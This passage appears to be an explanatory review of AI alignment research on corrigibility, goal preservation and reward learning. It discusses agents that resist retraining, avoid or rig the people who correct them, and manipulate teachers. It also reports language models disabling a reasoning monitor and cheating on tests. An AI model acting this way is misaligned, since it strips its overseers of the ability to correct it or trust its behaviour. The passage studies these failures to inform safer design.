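The TI-ignoring agent lets the engineers in because it sees no benefit in stopping them. It reasons just like the ignorant chess player. In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated this kind of reasoning as a fault, since the agent might wreck itself by accident. The 2021 work treats it as a way to let people correct an agent. Both assessments fit the lamp agent, which will not fight its engineers, protect itself from damage, or give up anything to get a better model.

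The grid of rocks and diamonds shows the same difference when a person corrects the reward function itself. In one version, the agent's initial reward function wrongly rewards rocks, and visiting the user corrects it. A TI-considering agent that judges by its current function avoids the user, while a TI-ignoring one does not. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that this difference may already exist between common algorithms. Q-learning, which values an action as if the best available actions will follow it, may be naturally TI-ignoring. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the actions the system actually takes, may be naturally TI-considering.

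Both claims assume that R stays fixed and that the predictive model is *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the engineers read the agent's belief states and shut down agents that worry them, the agent could have a separate motive to change its model. Claim 13 also requires that the agent not plan to treat its later model as evidence. For instance, engineers might retrain the model because they have discovered something about the wiring, and the new model would then give the agent information it wanted.

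If an agent is TI-ignoring, the engineers have to make R fit the new model. If they leave R reading the third number, the agent will accept the retraining and then heat the room.

### Translating the goal into new terms

An agent could also keep its goal by changing R together with the model. In the simple case, it would change R to read whichever number stands for the lamp in the new model. Everitt and colleagues say this option would appeal only to an agent that also looks ahead to the effects of changing its reward function. Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote that an agent may rewrite its goal to preserve it when adopting a new way of describing the world.

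The new model may have no number for the lamp. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this kind of problem an *ontological crisis*. An agent's ontology is its model of the world, including the things and states it recognises. De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its designers replace its ontology with a quantum one, atoms are no longer fundamental or clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not mention them.

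Designers can avoid such crises by defining the goal entirely in terms of observations, as AIXI does. A better model then changes how well the agent predicts its reward signal, but not what it wants. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world, and the signal is only a stand-in that the agent may manipulate. Designers therefore face a trade-off between an agent with utility over observations, which has a motive to use a delusion box, and an agent with utility computed from its model, which may have a motive to avoid changing that model.

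De Blanc's own approach translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. The translation can be uncertain, so a new state may correspond to either of two old states, each with probability 0.5. The utility of a new state is the average utility of its old counterparts, weighted by those probabilities. To find a good translation, a program searches for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model reproduce the other's behavior. If the program translates a state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by making the prediction in the model it started from. The two models' predictions of what the agent will sense should also match.

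De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end, or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The best translation from ten runs of the search was:

| Square in the new corridor | Counterpart in the old corridor | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old second square |
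|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right-hand end, as one would intuitively expect. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, which is to stand on the second square from the left. The middle square now earns half marks, although the old goal did not include half marks. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the new middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276.

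The right-hand end is an easy case because the agent can see when it has arrived. Any translation that preserves what the agent senses will tend to preserve that goal. The squares in the middle all look alike, so the program can distinguish them only by their positions relative to the ends. Many goals people care about, such as the happiness of Hibbard's dogs, are more like the middle squares, since no single observation identifies them.

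De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and the same set of actions.

### When is a better model worth the risk?

An agent that might misread its own goal after an upgrade has to weigh that danger against the benefit of better predictions. Suppose its present model gives it a 0.7 chance of achieving its goal. The new model would give it a 0.9 chance if R reads it correctly. If R misreads it, the agent will achieve nothing of what it now wants. Let m be the chance of a misreading. The agent should accept the new model if

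0.9 × (1 − m) > 0.7

which means that m must be below 2/9, or about 0.22. At m = 0.1, the new model is worth 0.81 and the agent accepts it. At m = 0.3, it is worth 0.63 and the agent refuses.

In general, the highest acceptable risk is 1 minus the old chance of success divided by the new one. An agent with a poor model will take large risks to replace it, and an agent with a good one will take hardly any:

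| Chance of success with the old model | Chance with the new model, read correctly | Highest acceptable risk of misreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.06 |

The agent would be more cautious if a misreading could do harm. If a misreading led to an outcome worth −1 instead of 0, the highest risk the agent would accept in the original example would fall from 0.22 to about 0.11.

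The agent can often do better by having a new model checked than by refusing it outright. Suppose m is 0.3, but someone can check, without error and at no loss to the agent, whether R reads the new model correctly. The agent will then adopt the new model if it passes and keep the old one if it fails, for an expected success of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84. The check therefore raises its chance of success by 0.14. Omohundro similarly expects self-improving systems to study themselves in detail before changing anything, because a subtle change to their goals could ruin their whole future.

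The check has to happen before the new model is installed, while the old model is still in control. If the new model were already installed and R misread it, the agent would want to heat the room, and would have its own reason to protect that goal from anyone trying to restore the old goal.

The agent also has to estimate the figure of 0.9 with its present model. The forecaster who measured accuracy with a strictly proper score expected her own credences to do best. For the same reason, an agent will expect a model that draws different conclusions from the same evidence to predict worse than its own, unless it has grounds to think otherwise. It might know that the new model learned from more data or has a better record. Without such grounds, the agent could refuse an excellent model even if it were certain that R would read it correctly.

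### Goals that accept updates

A TI-ignoring agent accepts updates because it ignores their effects when it plans. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) changes the agent's goal instead. It calls a goal *corrigible* if it gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates through channels its designers have approved.

The transformation begins by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it never pays to disable the channel or deceive the people using it. Each action then earns an immediate reward equal to the value it would have had under the original goal *if the agent had refused all updates*. The agent gets this reward whether it refuses or accepts, plus a small bonus for accepting. If the lamp agent's retraining counts as an update and the bonus is 0.01, its options are worth:

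| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Work on the lamp and refuse updates | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Work on the lamp and accept updates | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Disable the channel, then work and refuse updates | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Disable the channel, then work and accept updates | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The transformed agent works on the lamp as it would have before, but lets the engineers retrain it. It cares only about the reward for its present choice, so it has no future reward to protect. It also gets that reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its goal, or with how anyone evaluates it, would come too late to affect the reward.

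Hudson proves that this works for any *basic* goal, meaning one that places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. The proof concerns changes to the reward function, so it could cover retraining the predictive model only if designers counted that model as part of the goal. A lamp agent scored by the belief its present model supports would then seem to have a basic goal, but one scored by whatever belief it holds would not, because its reward would depend directly on which model it had.

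Hudson also tested the transformed goal on three language models by describing it to them in a prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it saw that they meant to cheat. When their stated goal was simply to pass the tests, and they knew how to disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated about 92% of the time, so the change affected whether they accepted shutdown, not how they did the task. This is evidence that the models can follow such a goal when someone explains it to them. Hudson leaves it to further experiments to find out whether training would instil the goal.

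### Trusting a successor

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study when an agent trusts its successor (its later self), meaning that it would not prefer to modify the successor if given the chance.

Their simplest theorem, presented as a sketch, concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could rewire itself with a soldering iron, or it could pretend to and then behave as the rewired robot would have. If utility depends only on outward behaviour, the two policies have the same utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

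Boris's case shows why that assumption matters. He could swallow the pill, or pretend to swallow it and then act as if he were sure that his brother was alive. An observer couldn't tell the difference, but only swallowing the pill would raise his credence from 1/3 to 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an agent that values the belief it holds. It can apply to the lamp agent, whose score depends on what its present model would conclude from its actions and observations.

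Trust is harder when the successor is more capable. Demski and colleagues want results that hold even if an agent can't predict what its successor will do, since an agent that could predict every choice wouldn't need a cleverer successor. Another of their theorems meets this condition. The agent doesn't need to know which actions its successor will choose, but it must know that the successor will follow the same decision rule and how good its choice will be. They compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The theorem also assumes that the agent and its successor judge everything by the same prior, which may not be true when an agent is deciding whether to accept a different predictive model.

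They add that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it never reaches a time when it has seen all the consequences. The lamp agent could learn from trials in which its engineers switched to a new model and later switched back, but it couldn't learn everything about a permanent change this way.

### Self-improvement that damages learning

An agent can also become hard to correct by changing how it learns. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) describe how self-modifications that raise an agent's utility can conflict with its ability to keep learning. These modifications might shrink the range of hypotheses the agent can represent, make it less sensitive to correction, or change how it decides which further modifications to accept.

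They give the example of a system that learns from both task rewards and human corrections, and gradually reduces the weight it gives to the corrections. If each correction initially removes half of the remaining error, three corrections leave 12.5% of the original error. If the system cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.05, three corrections leave about 86%. The system still runs the same updating procedure and may still be improving at its task, so someone who looked only at its performance could miss the change.

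This is a broader threat than the lamp agent's refusal to be retrained, because it also weakens ordinary updating, but the motive for it is less general. Good's theorem implies that an agent with utility over states has no reason to ignore free evidence about the world. It might still ignore evidence to save memory or computing time, or because the same channel also carries corrections to its goal. Wang and colleagues suggest that a system may learn that some kinds of feedback reduce its reward and alter itself to weaken their effect.

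Adding capacity can also do damage, because a system that can represent far more patterns than it has corrections to learn from can treat each correction as a special case and leave its general behaviour unchanged. Wang and colleagues summarise earlier work which found that standard guarantees of learning still hold after self-modification only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of every model the system could become.

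They support the wider argument mostly with theory, plus a small study on synthetic data, and don't claim to have shown the effect in deployed systems. They point to a similar problem in ordinary neural networks, which can lose the ability to learn from new experience after long training, even though they have no goal of resisting it. To catch the problem early, they propose testing how much a batch of corrections still changes a system, as well as how well the system performs.

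## An agent that is still learning its own goal

The lamp agent resists retraining because it already has a goal to protect. Designers could instead build an agent that doesn't yet know its goal and has to learn it from people while it works. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, showed that even this agent can have reasons to influence what people teach it or to avoid learning from them, although it relies on their correction to find out what to do.

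The agent starts with several candidate reward functions, each of which gives a number to every complete history of actions and observations. A *learning process* is a rule that takes a complete history and returns a probability for each candidate. The agent ranks its plans by

value = the sum, over all histories h, of P(h | plan) × (the sum, over all candidates R, of P(R | h) × R(h))

The agent therefore scores each history by the goal it will have learned by the end of that history. P(R | h) is the agent's belief about what it should want, so this score is a utility over beliefs.

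The formula uses the agent's later belief because using its present one would stop it learning. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, imagines an agent that thinks its goal is equally likely to be making cakes or causing deaths. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask a person which goal is right. If it judges its later actions by its present values, asking is worth 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. The agent shows goal-content integrity even though it is still learning its goal. If it judges those actions by the values it will have learned, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

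But an agent that judges by its later values has a motive to choose those values. Suppose a robot's owner is equally likely to give it an easy goal, which would be worth 10 to the robot, or a hard one, which would be worth 2. If the robot asks honestly which goal to adopt, it can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If it can word the question so that the owner always names the easy goal, it can expect 10. Or suppose the robot already has the easy goal, and the owner would change it to the hard one half the time if they spoke. The robot can then expect 6 if it stays within earshot and 10 if it keeps away, so it would give up as much as 4 to avoid the conversation.

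### Which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Banking is the easier goal and is worth 10 to the child, while medicine is worth 1.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can shift the conclusion it should expect to reach. It is *unriggable* if, from any point onwards, the average conclusion is the same whatever the agent does. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns its goal only by learning facts that its actions don't set. Formally, there must be a fixed probability P(R | μ) that R is correct in each possible environment μ, such that

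P(R | h) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The same child, following the same rule, can be in any of these positions, depending on what they believe about their parents:

| What the child believes | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
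| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree on a career, the child has a fact to discover, and asking either parent will reveal it. If the child knows that the parents disagree and which career each would name, choosing a parent amounts to choosing a career. When the parents answer independently, the child can't change the odds of either career by choosing whom to ask. But the mother may still be going to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and in that case neither career is the right one until the child picks a parent.

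Unriggability is conservation of expected evidence applied to goals. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the 2020 work, illustrates it with a coin that has already landed and will determine an agent's goal. If the agent looks, its credence in heads will go from 1/2 to either 1 or 0, with equal probability. If it doesn't look, its credence will stay at 1/2. Its expected credence is 1/2 either way, and only the variance differs. If the agent may also turn the coin over, it can make the expected credence any value it chooses.

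A Bayesian agent's credences about the coin or the parents obey this rule automatically, but its conclusions about its goal may not. Its designers write the method that turns answers into goals, and they can write one that doesn't correspond to any fact.

### When one property implies the other

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's expected conclusion depends only on its credences about the environment, and those obey conservation of expected evidence. Conversely, Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same average reward function after every history, so the two lead to the same behaviour. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough.

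*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* explains the result by imagining a ghost that has firm views on the child's career and possesses whichever parent the child asks. The child would hear the same answers with the same probabilities as from two independent parents, but a single fact, the ghost's views, would now determine the answers.

The two cases differ if the child learns more before asking. Suppose they find their mother's diary and read that she favours banking. The chance of hearing "banker" is now 1 from the mother and still 1/2 from the father, so the child can rig the process by choosing which parent to ask. Reading the ghost's diary would change both chances equally. A process that is unriggable but influenceable therefore stays unriggable only while the agent's ignorance is balanced in just the right way, and ordinary learning is likely to upset that balance.

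### Skipping the lesson

To show these failures in practice, Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid. Money lies one step north of the starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that hasn't asked anyone gives each career a weight of 1/2. Armstrong and colleagues took the mother's answer as the correct one and compared each agent's own score with its score by that standard:

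| What the agent believes about the answers | What it does | Its own score | Correct score | Score of an agent that uses the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, at even odds | Asks the father, then does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

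In the first case, the agent makes a trip to "learn" something it already knows. It is certain that its mother will say "banker", but her answer affects the learning process only once she has given it. Going straight to the money would leave the agent 0.4 better off whichever career was right, so the trip is a *dominated* choice, meaning another option is better by every goal the agent might have.

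In the second case, the agent refuses to learn. It has credence 1 that either parent would say "doctor". If it asked, the best it could do would be to visit the father and then fetch the stethoscope, for a score of 0.7. If it doesn't ask, banking keeps its weight of 1/2, and the money is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. The score depends on that weight, which doesn't change until a parent speaks, even though the agent already knows what they would say.

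An agent will also accept a lower score to influence which goal it learns. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and that asking the mother lowers the child's score by 1 by the standards of either career. The child still asks her, because they would then score 10 − 1 = 9 by the standards of banking, but only 1 by the standards of medicine after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher by both standards, with 10 instead of 9 for banking and 1 instead of 0 for medicine.

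Armstrong and colleagues prove that under an unriggable process, the best plan never guarantees less reward than another plan would earn on every candidate goal. Under any riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that the best plan does. A riggable agent may still behave sensibly, but only because of how its designers happened to match rewards to conclusions.

In *Reward function learning*, a household robot cooks two pizzas and then walks to a lever that sets its goal to cooking. The walk's only effect is to make the pizzas count toward that goal. Rigging can also appear after a small change in what an agent can do. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a forum bot that earns reward for admitting users who know a password. While the bot can only check what users type, it learns whether they know the password. Once it can also write to them, it may gain reward by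 giving away the password while appearing to ask for it.

### What an unbiased lesson allows

The third agent in the grid has an unriggable process and still does badly. It asks the father because he is closer. When the parents disagree, which happens half the time, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3 by the mother's standard.

An agent can even reverse what it will learn about its goal without biasing the learning process. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program whose side is decided by a coin toss. It is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance that it will want White to win is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. The program still makes the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

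*Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough* lists things an agent could do to the people it learns from without shifting their average answer. It could leave them alone, or ask them casually or emphatically. It could also build a machine that rewires their brains at random, or one that predicts their answer and makes them give the opposite one.

The agent may also care how much it learns, and how soon. Suppose work on either of the robot's goals has no value under the other. If the robot never asks, it will pursue the easy goal and can expect 0.5 × 10 = 5. Asking is worth 6, so the robot would give up as much as 1 to get an answer. The curvature rule applies here too, because the value of the robot's best choice is a convex function of its credence. Now suppose the owner won't decide until tomorrow and the delay reduces the value by 0.5. Waiting is then worth 5.5. If the process would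 also accept the result of a fair coin, the robot can toss one today and expect 6. The coin is as unbiased as the owner, but its result is unrelated to what the owner wants.

An uninfluenceable process would rule out the coin, but the robot would still gain 0.5 by getting the owner's answer a day early. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with this kind of motive might forcibly interrogate people about their preferences.

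In other cases an agent prefers to learn less. Armstrong returns to cakes and deaths, but now the agent can make three of one and only one of the other. It will find out which is easier just before it acts. If it never asks about its goal, it will make three of the easier item, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Suppose a reliable person would tell it that the right goal is whichever item is harder to make. This favours neither cakes nor deaths, so the agent's expected credence in each remains 1/2. But it would then make one of the harder item, for a utility of 1 instead of 1.5, so it would rather not be told.

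Good's theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because its score for staying ignorant leaves out what it knows the person would have said. Armstrong's solution requires that the agent's expected credence in each goal be the same whether or not it asks, *given any fact*. If the agent knew that deaths were easier, its credence that deaths were right would have to be 0 whether or not it asked. Armstrong doesn't know how to design an agent that meets this requirement in general, and suspects that it may be too strict.

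### Treating the correct goal as a fixed fact

One remedy is to define the correct reward function as a fact about the person that the agent can't change, and to treat what the person says or does as evidence about it. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning. The robot's credence in each goal is then an ordinary weight, like the forager's credence that the mushroom is safe, and the robot in effect has utility over states. If it words its question so that the owner must say "easy", it learns nothing from the answer. Its credence stays at 1/2, and it can expect only 5, compared with 6 if it asks honestly.

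Designers have to tell such an agent how people's words relate to what they want. The agent can't learn this from data, because it never observes the correct reward function. Suppose the owner always names the right goal, but the designers assumed the owner would be right only 80% of the time. When the owner says "hard", the robot's credence in the hard goal rises to 0.8. Pursuing the hard goal now has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and pursuing the easy one has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the robot keeps pursuing the easy goal. Its credence in the hard goal would have to exceed 5/6 before it switched. The robot has no motive to avoid being corrected by the owner, but it may not obey the correction.

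There may also be no fixed fact about people's preferences for the agent to learn. In the discussion below *Reward function learning*, its author argues that asking people about their preferences also helps to create them, and that there is no clear line between helping people make up their minds and manipulating them. A commenter on *Uninfluenceable agents*, by contrast, suggests that an optimist would respond to worries about rigging by saying that what the agent learns should of course depend only on how things stood at the start. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Each one either risks encouraging unwanted influence or makes the AI system too cautious.

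An uninfluenceable learning process can still produce a bad goal. *Reward function learning* points out that an agent could find out what an adult wants and do the opposite, or take its orders from an infant, and still be learning a fact it can't alter. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent that is certain from the start that its goal is to make its teacher smile. Nothing can rig this process, because it always reaches the same conclusion, but the agent has a strong motive to drug the teacher.

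### The goal it would have learned

Armstrong and colleagues propose a method that can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximise the reward that someone wrote on a piece of paper in an envelope an hour ago. The agent can only find out what the paper says. If the designers instead specify whatever reward the envelope will contain an hour from now, the agent can write the note itself. But if they specify the reward the envelope *would have contained* an hour from now had nobody switched the agent on, writing a note doesn't change the agent's goal.

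In general, designers choose a safe default policy, and the agent pursues the goal it would have learned by following that policy. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. The agent took the money or the stethoscope at once if it already knew what she would say. Otherwise it went to ask her, unless it knew that she and the father agreed, in which case it asked him because he was closer.

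*‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) applies the idea to a robot that checks guests' ages at a concert and later works at the bar. The robot earns reward for serving drinks to guests with an adult's wristband, so it gives everyone one at the door. Designers can make the reward depend on whether a guest would have had an adult's wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot then gains nothing by handing out extra wristbands, and it doesn't need to check every ID.

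This method avoids having to model how people's words relate to their wishes, but it needs a default policy that is both safe and informative, and the agent has to predict what would have happened under that policy. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent may ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the default policy. For example, if the owner changes their mind because of something the robot did, the robot may carry on as before. Armstrong and colleagues accept that any learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent".

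Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a process unriggable by adding a correction to the reward function after each action, so that the function's average never changes. This can produce strange goals, such as 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, which would reward an agent for failing at medicine.

### Compensating the agent for a change

*Indifference* methods leave the agent's goal open to change but remove its stake in whether the change happens. In Armstrong's version, an agent that switches from utility function u to utility function v gets

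v − E(v | the switch happens) + E(u | the switch fails)

The second term subtracts what the agent expects to gain under its new goal, and the third adds what it would have expected to gain under the old one. To make the third term meaningful, designers pass the instruction to switch goals through a random process that has a tiny chance of blocking it.

Suppose the robot is pursuing the easy goal and expects a utility of 10. If its owner switches it to the hard goal, it can expect 2 − 2 + 10 = 10, so it no longer has a reason to keep out of earshot. After the switch, the two added terms are constants, so they don't affect how it pursues the hard goal. Designers can add these terms without understanding the details of either utility function. For the robot at the concert, the compensation cancels any utility it would have gained later from extra wristbands.

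An indifferent agent doesn't resist correction, but it doesn't help either. Armstrong observes that an agent indifferent to its off button might still take the button apart for materials. It may also fail to maintain the machinery that updates its values, or build other agents without that machinery. An indifferent agent also ignores what it will want after a switch. If the robot expected its owner to switch it to the hard goal tomorrow, it would ruin its chances at that goal today to earn an extra 0.01 on the easy one.

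The compensation is also unstable. *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* points out that an agent could delete the compensation term without expecting to gain or lose anything, so it has no incentive to keep the term.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining an uninfluenceable learner with TI-ignoring planning. The agent would actively learn its goal, but would plan as if nobody would change the learning process. If the learning went wrong, people could replace the process with one that always returned the current reward function, and the agent would have no motive to stop them.

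### Two ways to describe the same lesson

Armstrong and colleagues treat the learning process as a rule that maps whole histories to goals, and don't assume there is a correct goal to find. Everitt and colleagues include the person's true reward function in their causal diagrams. They also divide what the agent observes into *states*, which the reward function scores, and *data*, which help the agent infer that function. In the grid, the money and the stethoscope would be part of the states, and the parents' answers would be part of the data.

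*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* translates each description into the other and finds them nearly equivalent. For uninfluenceable processes, the diagrams have almost the same shape. In both, the environment and one other factor determine the observations and the reward function. That factor is a rule linking environments to goals in one diagram and the person's true reward function in the other.

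Armstrong's approach can describe a process that doesn't learn about anything real, such as an agent writing its own instructions, and can show what the agent would give up to control that process. The diagrams make it easier to see how an agent might exploit the person. For instance, if the teacher's smiles counted only as data and the reward depended only on states, the agent could benefit from a smile only by learning from it.

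Everitt and colleagues also use the terms differently from Armstrong. They call a process *uninfluenceable* if its expected output is the same whatever the agent does, which is Armstrong's definition of *unriggable*. The designs they discuss as uninfluenceable do meet Armstrong's stricter definition of that term.

A commenter on the comparison explains the difference by analogy with medical trials. An unriggable process is like a treatment that has no effect on average, though it may still affect individual patients. An uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on any patient. When the parents answer independently, asking the father instead of the mother turns a banker into a doctor in a quarter of the possible worlds and a doctor into a banker in another quarter. These changes cancel out on average, but the choice of parent still decides the child's career in half of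 the possible worlds.
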